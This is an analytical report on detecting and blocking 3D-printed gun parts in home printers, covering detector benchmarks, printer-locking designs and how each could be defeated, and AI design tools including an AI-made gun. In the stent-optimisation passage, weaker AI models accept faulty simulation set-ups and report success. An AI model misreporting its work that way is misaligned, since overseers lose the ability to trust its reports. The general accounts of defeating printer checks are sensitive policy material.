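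Roscoe and colleagues suggested that several small changes to a model's surface might cause an AI detector to miss it. The benchmark is evidence against this, at least for the alterations it covers, since no single type of alteration brought any of the three shape-based detectors below about 99 percent accuracy. Its creators ran everything on one laptop and concluded that "the technology is there", which fairly describes their results for known conversion devices.

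| Study | Objects | Final test | Result | False positives on ordinary objects | Altered or new designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 4,000 models, apparently firearms and knives | 20 percent of the models | 99.72 percent accuracy | Not reported | No separate test of either |
| Li and colleagues, *C3PO* | 22 models in ten classes | 10,360 images | 92.1 to 93.6 percent accuracy | Not reported | New angles, but no new designs |
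| Li and colleagues, second dataset | 30 models, with four gun classes and six others | 9,500 images | 98.16 percent accuracy | Not reported | New angles, but no new designs |
| Columbia University, geometric signature | 28 conversion devices in about 9,200 versions, and 4,400 ordinary shapes | About 4,000 device shapes and 1,000 ordinary ones | Missed 2 devices | 0 in 1,000 | Altered designs, but no new ones |

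The benchmark is much less informative about new designs. Its creators acknowledge that the detectors will miss a novel device that is not in the catalogue. They also gave the detectors the complete 3D model, which is the easiest case, and did not test G-code.

They expect the same methods to work on other gun parts once they add data on those parts. This is plausible for exact copies and light alterations, but frames may be harder to recognise. A conversion device has to fit a particular factory pistol, which limits how much its design can vary, whereas people have designed frames for many different guns. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, regards the number and variety of printed-gun designs as a significant challenge for detection. The benchmark includes only 28 devices, while Schaufelbühl and colleagues counted more than 1,000 designs.

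Zero false alarms in 1,000 objects could still mean a false positive rate as high as about 0.3 percent, or 3,000 wrongly flagged jobs in every million. When a test of n independent cases produces no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The real rate may be far lower, but 1,000 objects are too few to show it. The benchmark's creators want a false positive rate below 0.01 percent and a miss rate below 0.1 percent before anyone deploys such a system, and say they would need datasets 10 to 100 times larger to guarantee those rates.

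### What companies sell

Companies have offered software to detect gun parts for years. Soon after the Liberator appeared, the Danish firm Create it REAL announced software that compares each component with a database of gun parts and shuts down if it finds a match, according to Vice's *New Software Will Prevent You from Accidentally Printing a Gun*. The Spanish company Print&Go later introduced 3D GUN'T, which 3D Printing Journal's *Forbidden by software* says combines AI and pattern matching. 3DPrinterOS, an American maker of printer management software, is developing an algorithm with a laboratory at Montclair State University in New Jersey. The algorithm will look for "unique design signatures", according to 3DPrint.com's *Software Advances Aim to Curb Illegal 3D Printing of Firearms*.

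These descriptions come from announcements and count as untested claims. No company seems to have published both a detection rate and a false positive rate from an independent test. When 3DPrinterOS announced its project, Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* suggested that catching 90 percent of gun parts would probably be "pretty good", but warned about false positives. False positives matter more than the detection rate, because almost everything people print is harmless.

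### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when very few print jobs are gun parts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000,000 print jobs would produce gun parts, and that a detector catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other jobs. On average it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly 1 alarm in 106 is right. If it wrongly flags only 0.001 percent of the other jobs, it raises about 10 false alarms, and about half of its alarms are right.

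At the Columbia target of 0.01 percent, there would be about 100 false alarms, and roughly 1 alarm in 12 would be correct. Raising the detection rate from 95 to 100 percent would barely change these proportions, because it would add only half a true alarm.

Nobody knows how many print jobs produce gun parts. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) cites a Justice Department report on privately made guns that police found in criminal cases and referred to federal authorities. The annual number rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the report did not separate printed guns from the rest. If 100 per million jobs produced gun parts, ten times the rate in the example, the first detector would be right about once in 12 alarms instead of once in 106.

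The harm from a false alarm depends on how the printer responds. If it only refuses the job, someone who prints one object a week would be wrongly refused about once in 19 years at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, which is a small nuisance. If it also reported the owner to the police, officers following up the reports would spend nearly all their time on innocent people. False alarms are therefore a strong argument against automatic reporting, but a much weaker one against blocking.

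False alarms would affect some users more than others, because the same kinds of shape would keep confusing the detector. A costume maker or a designer of small mechanisms might have one every week, while someone who prints vases might never have one. Even a low average rate would add up across many printers. China exported nearly two million printers to the United States in 2025. If each ran one job a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 100,000 wrongful refusals a year, and a rate of 0.001 percent would produce about 1,000.

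### Why shape does not settle function

Software would still misidentify some parts however well it measured shapes, because different objects can have nearly the same shape. A gun barrel is a tube, and so are many plumbing and machine parts. Brackets, springs and levers appear in both guns and household equipment. Weinberg points out that a switch for a gun's safety looks a lot like a switch for a door. He adds that expensive engineering software can predict where a part will come under stress but cannot determine whether a spring belongs in a door, a shock absorber or a catapult.

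Adafruit, an American electronics company, made a similar argument in its analysis of the New York proposal, which 3D Printing Industry reported: "You cannot reliably detect firearms from geometry alone." The claim is too sweeping for close copies of known designs, which the Columbia detectors recognised almost every time. It is much more convincing for single generic components and uncatalogued designs.

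The opposite mistake is to flag something that looks like a gun but cannot work as one. Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns* quotes Thingiverse's policy, which bans functional firearms and critical gun parts but welcomes costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas. Software that enforced this policy by shape alone would have to tell a realistic prop from a working gun, and also recognise a frame that may not look much like a gun to a layperson on its own.

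The 2018 image datasets blur the line between real guns and imitations. Li and colleagues put a Beretta prop gun in the pistol class, which counted as a gun, while toy guns counted as harmless. A network trained on those labels learns what guns look like, which is also what prop makers try to copy. The Columbia benchmark avoided this problem by using real conversion devices, but its ordinary shapes were household objects and mechanical parts. A test of false alarms should also include props and toys.

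People can also change a part's shape without affecting how it works, or divide it into pieces that are hard to identify on their own. Fabbaloo argues in *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* (2026) that there are so many possible shapes that detection is "essentially impossible". The Columbia results contradict this for lightly altered copies. The objection is stronger for divided or substantially reworked designs, which the benchmark does not seem to cover.

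Engineers could try to test whether an object would work as a gun part. 3D Printing Journal's *Six levels of 3D printer security against 3D-printed guns* describes hypothetical software that would simulate whether a printed object could withstand the loads in a gun. This would take longer than matching shapes and would also flag strong machine parts and tools. The Columbia benchmark's creators likewise think that detecting new designs would require methods that assess whether a shape could function as a device. Nobody seems to have published a working detector of this kind. The need for one will grow if AI tools can generate gun parts that aren't in any library.

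Even a perfect test of a part's function would not reveal the user's intent or legal status. A licensed manufacturer and a person barred from owning guns can send identical files to identical printers. The file does not show whether the user has a licence, so the software would have to block both users or get that information elsewhere.

### Stopping the common files

Supporters of blocking reasonably reply that a filter can be useful without catching every gun part, if it stops the most widely circulated files and the people who would not bother to look for another way. The June version of California's bill reflected this idea. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it required detectors, at a minimum, to recognise files "commonly shared on internet forums" and modified versions of them. The Columbia results suggest that software can meet that standard for conversion devices.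 It would stop a teenager who downloads a popular design and tries to print it.

The reply depends on most people printing designs that are already in the library. 3D Printing Journal compares shape matching to antivirus software that recognises known viruses and needs constant updates. A library can keep up if makers mostly use a few popular designs for years, but it will always be behind if they move to each new release within weeks.

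An independent test could settle much of this. The testers would freeze a detector's library and alarm threshold on a fixed date, then try it on exact copies, altered copies and designs released after that date, and report each result separately. People who did not help build the detector should make the alterations, and the test should cover both frames and conversion devices, from both design files and G-code. To show a false-positive rate below 0.001 percent, the testers would need to run about 300,000 ordinary jobs without a false alarm. That number is realistic, since *Srch3D*, a research project on searching for 3D models, assembled 298,056 design files for a general object classifier. The sample should include many props, toys, tubes and brackets, with a separate error rate for each.

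The testers would then need to compare the library with the printed guns that police recover over the following year. If nine in ten came from designs that the detector caught, the supporters would be right that a filter for common files covers most of the problem. If half came from newer designs, the detector would miss those designs even if it had done well in the laboratory. New York's police reports on printed guns could supply these figures if officers record which design each gun came from.

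## Making the printer obey the check

A gun detector is useless if the printer will run jobs the detector has not cleared, and most home printers today will run almost anything. They follow G-code line by line without any model of the finished object. All3DP's *Is Your 3D Printer a Security Risk?* describes a 2025 study in which security researchers hid 593 malicious commands in print files, and popular machines carried out 278 of them.

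The June 2026 version of California's bill named two designs for making a printer refuse unchecked jobs. One puts the detector in the firmware, and the other makes the printer accept jobs from only one slicer. The draft also allowed alternatives, such as an authentication handshake between programs. Legislators removed these designs from the final act, but they remain the obvious candidates for whoever writes the rules in California or New York.

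EFF points out that an earlier version of the bill required technology that would stop a technically skilled user, while the June version required only that the technology make foreseeable attempts at evasion much less likely.

### How a printer can verify a job

A printer can use a digital signature to confirm where a file came from. The signer keeps a private key secret, and the printer stores a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. In RSA, a widely used signature system, the process works roughly like this:

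1. The signer's software calculates a hash of the file m, written H(m).
2. It calculates the signature s = H(m)ᵈ mod n, where d is the private key, n is a very large public number, and "mod n" means the remainder after division by n.
3. The printer calculates sᵉ mod n, where e is the other public number, and compares the answer with its own hash of the file.

If the two match, the file came from someone with the private key and nobody has changed it since. A home printer can easily do this calculation because it doesn't need to interpret the file's contents. Bambu Lab's *Security Whitepaper* lists support for RSA signatures in its cheaper P1 and A1 series as well as its more expensive X1 and H2 series.

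The firmware must also be signed, or an owner could install a version that skips every other check. A manufacturer can prevent this by building in a chip that verifies the firmware each time the printer starts. The technology exists: Stratasys advertises signed firmware and tamper-proof startup on its F3300, an industrial machine. Every design in the California draft depends on this protection, but many home printers were built to let owners change the firmware.

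### Checking jobs in the firmware

With a firmware check, the detector runs inside the printer and evaluates all G-code, whichever program produced it, so owners can keep using any slicer. The manufacturer has to sign the firmware and the updates to the library of gun parts, but nobody has to sign individual jobs.

This design requires the most computing on the printer itself, which has to reconstruct the shape from G-code. EFF thinks many printers could not do this and expects manufacturers to use a server instead. A manufacturer could add a faster processor at extra cost, but nobody seems to have published a detector that runs on a home printer's own hardware.

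If the check runs on a server, the manufacturer also has to decide whether the printer should work when it cannot reach that server. Blocking printing would stop lawful users from printing whenever the service failed, but allowing it would let anyone avoid the check by disconnecting the printer.

The main weakness is that a user can replace the firmware or the board it runs on. Doing so removes the detector, but the motors and heater still work.

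### Accepting jobs from one slicer

The single-slicer design moves the detector to the owner's computer. The slicer checks the design file and produces signed instructions only if the file passes. The printer rejects any job without a valid signature.

An ordinary computer can probably compare the shapes, since Columbia University's shape-matching detector ran on a laptop. Fabbaloo objected that the comparison would take considerable computing power and require sending gigantic files over a network, but neither problem seems serious if the slicer does it locally. The slicer would still have to download updates to the library, as EFF notes, but that reveals much less about an owner than uploading every design.

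The private key is difficult to store securely. If it is in the slicer, it is on a computer the owner controls, and anyone who extracted it could approve jobs for every printer that accepts it. The manufacturer would then have to issue a new key and update both the slicers and the printers. Keeping the key on a server protects it better, but the slicer then needs a connection for every job. The slicer could send only the hash to keep the design private, but the server could not confirm that an unmodified slicer had checked the file.

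### A handshake between programs

The draft mentioned a handshake as a possible way to allow open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, but the bill's definitions did not explain how it would work. In a typical handshake, the printer sends the slicer a random number, and the slicer returns an answer that it can calculate only with a secret key. The number changes each time, so an old answer won't work. A manufacturer could give keys to several approved slicers, so owners would have some choice of software.

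A handshake takes little computing power and does not need the internet. In the comments on Hackaday's *New Bambu Lab Firmware Update Adds Mandatory Authorization Control System* (2025), a reader who claimed to have made the Ultimaker 3's firmware described a local version, in which the owner pressed a button on the printer once to pair it with a computer, and the two machines then shared a secret.

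That handshake showed that the owner had approved the computer. A gun-blocking handshake would have to show that the owner had not altered the slicer, which is much harder for the printer to verify. A modified program that still had a valid key would pass. Open-source developers would have particular trouble because they cannot hide a key in code they publish.

One compromise would be a small, locked program that checks jobs from any open-source slicer for guns before approving them. Owners could change everything else. This resembles the exception in the June bill, which according to EFF allowed open-source tools only if they included compliant blocking software.

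| Design | What needs a signature or key | What goes online | Computing power | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware check | The firmware and library updates | Library updates, or every job if a server does the checking | High for the printer, unless a server does the work | Replaced firmware or electronics |
| Single slicer | The firmware, library updates and every job | Library updates, and a request for each job if a server holds the key | Moderate for the owner's computer, low for the printer | A leaked signing key, or replaced firmware or electronics |
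| Handshake | The firmware and each approved program | Possibly nothing except updates | Low for the handshake, moderate for the detector | A modified program with a valid key, or replaced firmware or electronics |

### Why printers are harder to lock than phones

Phone manufacturers prevent most owners from running unapproved system software. They can do this because the processor, storage and radio come as one sealed product, and an owner who replaced the main board would in effect have a different phone. A home printer is a frame with some motors and a heater, controlled by a separate board, so an owner can replace the board and keep the useful part of the machine.

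The history of home 3D printing makes enforcement harder for regulators. Paper printers are mostly proprietary, while many desktop 3D printers descend from open-source projects, according to Weinberg, as reported in 3D Printing Industry's *3D Printer Gun Screening Laws Tested by Technical and Enforcement Doubts*. Owners routinely modify their 3D printers, and volunteers maintain firmware such as Marlin and Klipper for many machines. In 3DPrint.com's *Why California's 3D Printer Bill Worries the Industry*, David Tobin says many people use modified firmware and write their own instructions for the print head.

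Some owners build their own printers. The Voron Project publishes designs for them, and its representative, Steve Peterson, opposed the California bill at a hearing in April 2026, according to Make: magazine. The coalition of technology and civil rights groups told the Public Safety Committee that people can build such machines from commonly available components. Both states regulate the sale of printers, but neither law clearly covers an unassembled set of motors, rails and electronics. Courts might treat a complete kit as a printer, much as the Supreme Court accepted that some gun kits count as firearms. They could hardly do the same for parts bought separately, since the same motors and electronics go into many other machines.

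Out-of-state sales are a smaller problem than they appear, because a Californian could buy an unblocked printer in Nevada only if shops there still sold one. The Syracuse Law Review article *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that the economic weight of New York and California will push manufacturers to change their printers for all markets. EFF, which opposes both states' laws, makes the same prediction because maintaining two versions of the software and two inventories would not be cost-effective. That is plausible for the four companies that dominate home printing, but a small manufacturer might stop selling to New York and California and keep selling unblocked printers everywhere else.

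### How owners received Bambu Lab's authorisation system

In January 2025, Bambu Lab announced firmware with a mandatory authorisation system that controlled which software could operate the printer. The system was unrelated to guns, but it helps show how owners might react to a required check.

Hackaday's readers disagreed about it. One was surprised that the printers did not already have authentication. Another planned to disconnect their printer from the internet, even though they could no longer start prints remotely, and preferred the independent program OrcaSlicer to Bambu Lab's own app. Commenters on a hardware site are not typical owners, but they are the kind of people who would write a workaround.

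The company also heard from commercial customers who relied on other firms' software to run many printers at once. It responded with a "Developer Mode" that lets that software bypass some of the new controls, according to All3DP's *Bambu Lab's New Trust Center Lists Everything It's Doing*. All3DP presents this as evidence that the company listens to professional users.

Such a compromise works for security because the owner and the manufacturer both want to keep strangers out, and an owner who turns the protection off mostly adds to their own risk. But the people most likely to turn off a gun-blocking check are the ones it is meant to stop. A regulator would therefore have to forbid a Developer Mode or restrict it to verified businesses, and print farms would lose some of the flexibility they asked for. EFF warns that the worst of the proposed laws would criminalize accommodations and workarounds.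 California's final act contains no such crime, but the state's Department of Justice could still decide that a printer with an off switch does not comply.

The episode also showed that a manufacturer can change the rules for printers it has already sold. Bambu Lab or Creality could in principle add a gun check to millions of existing machines through an update. Neither state requires this, and owners who object could refuse the update or keep the printer offline.

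### How long unblocked printers would remain in use

Existing machines are exempt from California's law, as Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reported . The effect of a sales ban therefore depends on how quickly the installed base wears out. If owners retire a fraction r of the old machines each year, the number left after t years is:

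Nₜ = N₀ × (1 − r)ᵗ

Here N₀ is the number of machines in use when the ban begins. If owners retire 15 percent of them each year, 44 percent (0.85⁵) remain after five years and 20 percent after ten. If every manufacturer in the world added blocking in 2029, when owners may have 40 million consumer printers, nearly 18 million unblocked machines would still be in use in 2034 and about 8 million in 2039.

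The 15 percent rate is an illustration, and the share of machines still in use after ten years depends heavily on it. At 10 percent a year, 35 percent of the machines would last that long, while at 25 percent only 6 percent would. If every printer lasted only about five years, as China Insights Consultancy seems to have assumed, the exempt machines would be gone by 2034. Five years seems too short for a machine with replaceable parts.

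Old printers would also become a smaller share of the total as people bought new ones. If the number in use doubled in five years, the 44 percent of old printers that survived would make up only 22 percent of all printers. This helps with a teenager who happens to have a printer at home, because that printer would increasingly be a new one. It helps much less with people who want to make guns, since they can look for an old machine and would be the least likely to retire one.

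If China keeps exporting printers to the United States at the 2025 rate, each year of delay before a ban would add nearly two million unblocked machines. About 380,000 of them would still be working ten years after their sale.

### Can a general-purpose machine refuse one use?

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), he accepts the aim of New York's proposal but compares it with digital rights management (DRM), the software that restricts copying of films and music. Both, he writes, involve "trying to prevent general-purpose computers from doing specific things". He credits the writer Cory Doctorow, who spoke about the general problem in 2011 and wrote about printed guns in 2018.

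The argument starts from the fact that a general-purpose computer can run any program. Nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except a particular kind. A manufacturer can only add another program that checks what the owner is trying to do and sometimes blocks it. An owner with full control of the machine could remove that program, so the manufacturer has to take some of that control away. The owner ends up with a machine that monitors its user, is controlled by somebody else, or both.

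The argument is right about control, because every design in the California draft requires firmware that the owner cannot freely replace. It is less convincing about surveillance, because a slicer could check a file against a downloaded library and block it without reporting it to anyone. 3D Printing Journal describes a "fundamental paradox" in which more effective blocking interferes more with privacy and autonomy. That is true of its most extreme examples, such as cameras that watch the print and servers that inspect every file, but a government could accept a weaker check that keeps files at home.

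The comparison with DRM also has limits. Once one expert removes the restrictions from a film, everyone else can watch the copy, but unlocking one printer leaves all the others locked. EFF replies that skilled users would find workarounds and publish them, and that anyone able to print a gun today could then follow the instructions. How far this is true depends on the workaround. A modified design file would be as easy to share as a film, and a novice would only have to download it. Replacing a printer's electronics would take each owner some time, money and confidence, even with good instructions.

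According to 3D Printing Industry, supporters of technical controls argue that imperfect obstacles could deter opportunistic misuse, help police with tracing and serve as one layer among several. If a 14-year-old downloads a pistol frame and the family printer blocks it, he has to decide whether to rebuild his parents' machine. Some would, but it is hard to believe that all would. Nobody has measured how many would give up, and fewer would if a friend had an older printer without the check.

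Phillip Torrone of Adafruit raises a different objection, quoted in Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful*: "We don't require table saws to scan wood for weapon shapes." He argues that governments should prosecute people who make illegal things. The analogy is weaker than it sounds because a printer can turn a stranger's file into a finished part unattended, while a table saw requires skill, which has limited its misuse without any software. Torrone's point is stronger for milling machines, which New York's law also covers and which usually take more skill to operate than printers.

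### Privacy and offline use

Lawful users would bear most of the burden, since they run almost all of the jobs. Their biggest loss may be the privacy of their designs, if manufacturers check files on a server. Many businesses use consumer printers for prototypes, and EFF warns that scanning could expose unreleased products to the manufacturer, to governments or, after a data breach, to anyone. Because Chinese companies make nearly all home printers, some American firms would have another reason not to upload their work.

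EFF warns that if checks spread beyond guns, a printer might refuse to make a repair part because a company had asserted a trademark. Neither state's law authorises this, but once a printer has to consult a list of forbidden shapes, adding other kinds of shapes takes little work. To prevent this, a legislature could limit the list to gun parts and require manufacturers to publish how many entries it contains and who added them.

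Some owners deliberately keep their printers off the internet. Fabbaloo notes that companies in regulated industries, particularly those doing military work, may have no legal alternative. Offline printers could still run the check. Bambu Lab already lets owners of some printers install firmware from an SD card, and a manufacturer could distribute library updates the same way. But regulators would have to decide how old a library may become before the printer stops working. A one-month limit would require someone to carry a card to every offline printer twelve times a year, while without any limit, the prints of an owner who never updated would be checked only against old designs.

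### Schools, small firms and volunteers

According to 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*, Adafruit expects schools to face recurring licence fees and forced upgrades, and fears that students could no longer freely modify designs or work offline. The concern about students' freedom applies mainly to systems that need a server's approval before each print. With a local check, students could change a design as often as they liked, as long as it did not resemble a gun part. The fees are harder to avoid, because somebody has to pay for updates throughout the life of the printer.

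Small manufacturers would pay more per machine. Suppose licensing and maintaining a detector costs $500,000 a year. A company that sells a million printers a year would spend 50 cents on each, while one that sells 2,000 would spend $250, about the price of an entry-level printer. EFF's Cliff Braun told California legislators that the largest manufacturers could "trivially absorb the cost of compliance", according to Make: magazine. A state could reduce this disadvantage by funding a detector that any manufacturer could use for free.

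Locking a printer to one slicer also makes its owner dependent on the manufacturer. EFF points out that manufacturers' slicers are often based on outdated open-source software, and that owners could be unable to use their printers if the company went out of business. It also expects manufacturers to use the lock to sell their own materials, as paper-printer companies do with ink. Regulators could require companies to deposit their signing keys with a third party, which would release a final update if the company failed. That update would have to keep the gun check working without the company's support.

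Adafruit proposes warnings at the point of sale instead of file scanning, legal protection for sellers and an independent assessment of feasibility, which New York's working group partly provides. It also wants the laws to fully exempt open-source firmware, which would spare volunteers a task that Fabbaloo thinks none of them would take on. But if manufacturers could sell printers with exempt firmware, they could avoid the requirement by shipping Marlin, and if owners could install it on any printer, the check would be optional.

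The final laws restrict volunteers less than the early California bill would have. Neither sales ban applies to people who only publish firmware, because they are not selling printers. Volunteers would still face a technical obstacle, because a printer that starts only with the manufacturer's signed firmware would reject Marlin even though its owner had every legal right to install it. But if a printer accepted Marlin, its gun check would be easy to remove.

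## What AI adds: designs and machine operation on request

Checking print jobs against a library of known guns becomes less useful once software can draw a new part on request. AI can now take over four tasks that used to need a trained person: producing a shape from a description, adapting an existing design, optimising a design for strength or weight, and preparing and running the print. As of late 2026, it does well with single parts that have exact dimensions, but poorly with mechanisms whose parts have to work together. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and comparisons with reference shapes, and few researchers have printed and used the results.

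### From a description to a design file

Text-to-CAD software produces a design file from a description in words. Many current systems use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write a short program that builds the shape. CadQuery, a design library for the programming language Python, is a popular choice because language models already write Python well, according to *Clarify Before You Draw* (2026). The program contains each dimension as a number, so a user can change a dimension and run the program again.

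Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani (2026), in *CADSmith*, describe a system that checks its own work:

1. A planning model turns the request into a list of components, dimensions and constraints.
2. A coding model writes the CadQuery program, with extracts from the library's manual to help it.
3. The system runs the program and measures the solid that results. If the program crashes, a model corrects it, up to three times.
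4. A stronger model compares the request with the code, the measurements and pictures of the shape from three angles.
5. If that model finds a fault, another one rewrites the program and the check starts again, up to five times.

The researchers wrote 100 requests, from plain boxes to a flanged shaft coupling, and a reference design for each. One of their measures was intersection over union:

IoU = volume of (A ∩ B) / volume of (A ∪ B)

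Here A is the generated shape and B is the reference. IoU is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. With a single unchecked attempt, the code ran for 95 of the 100 requests and the median IoU was 0.81. With the checks, the code ran every time and the median rose to 0.96. The pictures mattered most for the 25 hardest parts. Without them, the average surface error on those parts was 35 times higher, because some shapes had plausible measurements but the wrong form.

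One faulty part, the frame of a small drone, still passed. It had narrow gaps between its arms and hub that neither the measurements nor the pictures showed. The researchers judged the frame unsuitable for manufacture.

Those requests gave every dimension in millimetres, which few ordinary users could do. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real requests for factory equipment, including descriptions, drawings and product photographs. Programs written by the six largest models ran between 57 and 81 percent of the time, and the IoU ranged from 0.28 to 0.54. The two studies used different parts and models, so their scores are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that AI has taken over drawing a part more fully than specifying it. Someone who can list every dimension of a part has already done much of the design. *Clarify Before You Draw* addresses this by having the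 software check the request for gaps and contradictions before it writes any code.

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026), in *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, tested 13 AI systems on 100 tasks in September 2026. They gave each result a score g for its geometry and a score s for its dimensions, both between 0 and 1, and combined them:

r = 2gs / (g + s)

The formula gives a low score to a part that is right in only one respect. Two systems got every required dimension of a mechanical connector right but scored only 0.265 on geometry, so their combined score was 0.42. The best average was 55 percent for parts described in words and 85 percent for parts shown in an engineering drawing. When a system had to build a part and then a modified version, the best average fell to 44 percent. About 30 percent of all attempts scored zero. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took only about 14 minutes and $3 per task, so a patient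 user could try many times.

The models are also improving quickly. On the drawings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 percent, and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 85 percent with the same supporting software.

A machine's parts must work together as well as have the right shapes. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models' designs for 46 types of mechanism, including clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters, in a physics simulation. At least one model succeeded on 34 of the 46. The strongest model solved only five of the 15 most complex mechanisms, and all four did worst on mechanisms whose parts have to engage, slide, lock and release. Structured tests with detailed feedback helped a great deal. GPT-6 Astra solved 22 mechanisms with the full testing system, but only 8 when it had simulation tools and chose its own tests.

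### Adapting and optimising a design

Adapting a proven design is often easier than starting from nothing, but many shared files are awkward to edit. An STL file stores a surface as triangles, with no record of which ones form a hole or a gear tooth. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) describes software that rebuilds such a surface as an editable program. On 23 parts, the software scored 0.933 out of 1 using a locally run model with 27 billion parameters. Large commercial models scored no more than 0.59 on the same parts, but they had the much harder task of working from only four pictures of each part.

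Other systems change a design so that it will print. Melted plastic needs something beneath it, so surfaces that lean out too far tend to sag. A slicer can add temporary supports but cannot redesign the object. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) used fixed geometric rules to find such overhangs in a birdhouse. A language model then recommended changes to the shape, and the software turned the birdhouse to a better angle before making those changes. A second model inspected pictures of the result. This demonstration on one birdhouse does not establish a success rate.

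AI-generated shapes can also look finished but be unusable because they lack interiors. *Functionalizing AI-Generated 3D Shapes via Interior Geometry Construction* (2026) describes a method for adding them. The printed examples include a vase that holds a paper flower, a watering can that pours and a cabinet with working drawers.

Software optimises a part by repeatedly changing its dimensions and simulating the result. In *Mechanical Engineering Skills* (2026), an engineer asks an AI agent for a light plastic lattice about two and a half times stiffer vertically than sideways. The agent first asks how thin a wall the printer can make and how stiff the lattice must be, then searches for a suitable pattern and returns a printable file.

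The most impressive optimisation result is for a medical stent, a small metal tube that holds a blood vessel open. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra adjusted about 1,650 values in the stent's design and reduced the strain in the bends by 32 percent. It was limited to 15 simulations, and the model fees were $19. A standard industrial optimiser with the same limit managed about a tenth. However, a person had to set up the simulation, because weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. A novice at home could not easily tell a sound simulation from a faulty one.

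### Preparing and running the print

AI can help choose print settings, watch the print and correct it. *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that most existing systems answer questions, monitor prints or diagnose defects, and that few advise the user on a particular 3D design before printing. *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026) describes a system that does. Its language model suggests which fault to fix next, while a conventional optimisation program makes most decisions about settings.

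In a system called LLM-3D Print, a camera photographs each layer, a language model looks for defects, and the system changes the printer's settings before the next layer. It detected and corrected common faults about as well as a person, according to *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization* (2026).

George and colleagues note that LLM-3D Print needed custom firmware to make those changes during the print, so it would not work on a printer that accepts only its manufacturer's firmware. A regulator could avoid that conflict by requiring a new gun check only when the shape changes. An AI could then correct temperature or speed without a new check, but would have to resubmit the object if it changed the shape partway through.

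| Study | Task | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkley and colleagues | Shape from words | 100 requests with exact dimensions | Code ran every time, median IoU 0.96 |
| Li and colleagues, *RealCADBench* | Part from words, drawings or pictures | 1,745 real industrial tasks | Programs ran 57 to 81 percent of the time, IoU 0.28 to 0.54 |
| Chen and colleagues | Editable part from words or a drawing | 100 tasks, 13 systems | Best overall score 61 percent |
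| Zhang and colleagues | Working mechanism from a request | 46 types, four models | At least one model solved 34 in simulation |
| *CADMAGEDDON* | Editable program from a surface | 23 parts | Score of 0.933 out of 1 |
| George and colleagues | Adapting a part for printing | A birdhouse | Found and corrected the overhangs |
| Starostina and colleagues | Less strain in a part | One stent, 15 simulations | 32 percent reduction |

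### What still has to happen in the physical world

A better design file can only partly make up for weak material. Printed plastic tends to split between layers and softens with heat, and its strength varies with the printer's condition and the moisture in the material. Software can thicken a wall or turn the part so that the load runs along the layers, but it cannot make plastic as strong as steel. Precision also depends on the machine. A part can print a fraction of a millimetre off even when the file is correct, which is enough to jam a close-fitting joint.

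Most of the benchmarks leave out these problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing their checks does not guarantee that a part can be manufactured, and their tasks exclude assemblies. Zhang and colleagues tested whole assemblies but measured success rates in simulation. They printed one design, a device for lifting and retrieving cups, which a person operated by hand.

George and colleagues describe a rare outdoor test of AI design. Their AI system, RocketSmith, helped design four hobby rockets and prepared the files for printing their parts. All four flew, but only two came back fit to fly again, and the altitude predictions were at best 84 percent accurate. People supplied the motors, assembled the rockets and launched them. When an AI assistant suggests a test, a person still has to carry it out, and that person can be injured if a test of a dangerous object fails.

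Home machines for other materials are less mature than plastic printers. The practical home machine for metal is still a computer-controlled mill. Printers that fuse metal powder with a laser remain mainly industrial, partly because the powder is hazardous. AI can already help with these printers' settings. For example, researchers have built a system that estimates when an alloy's powder will fail to fuse properly, but its user still needs a printer. Hobbyists can make simple circuit boards at home and solder parts onto them, but the chips come from factories. No consumer machine seems able to make chemicals on request.

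AI-run laboratories show how much equipment that would take. In 2023, A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, ran for 17 days and, according to its creators, made dozens of new inorganic compounds. Its robots used furnaces, analytical instruments and a stock of prepared powders. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the products and that none was new. Automating the work proved easier than automating reliable checks of the products. A home machine would have the same difficulty, and it would also have cheaper instruments and nobody trained to notice a mistake.

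### How much AI adds when tested gun files are free

In October 2026 Cody Wilson of Defense Distributed announced what he called the first AI-made gun, along with the model that designed it, which he had trained on a large library of existing gun files. The gun closely resembles his single-shot Liberator of 2013, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. A firearms historian who examined the design for The Verge thought the AI had left a trigger guard unfinished. Hawking (2026), in *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*, relays that criticism and adds that the grip appears to be upside down.

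Wilson says he designed the gun through ordinary conversation with the model and that anyone could do the same. But he has experience that most users lack, and one finished gun does not show how many attempts failed or how often a novice would succeed. Justin Wagner of Everytown objects to Wilson's aim as much as to the gun. He told The Verge that Wilson "wants to lower the barrier to entry" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds Like*).

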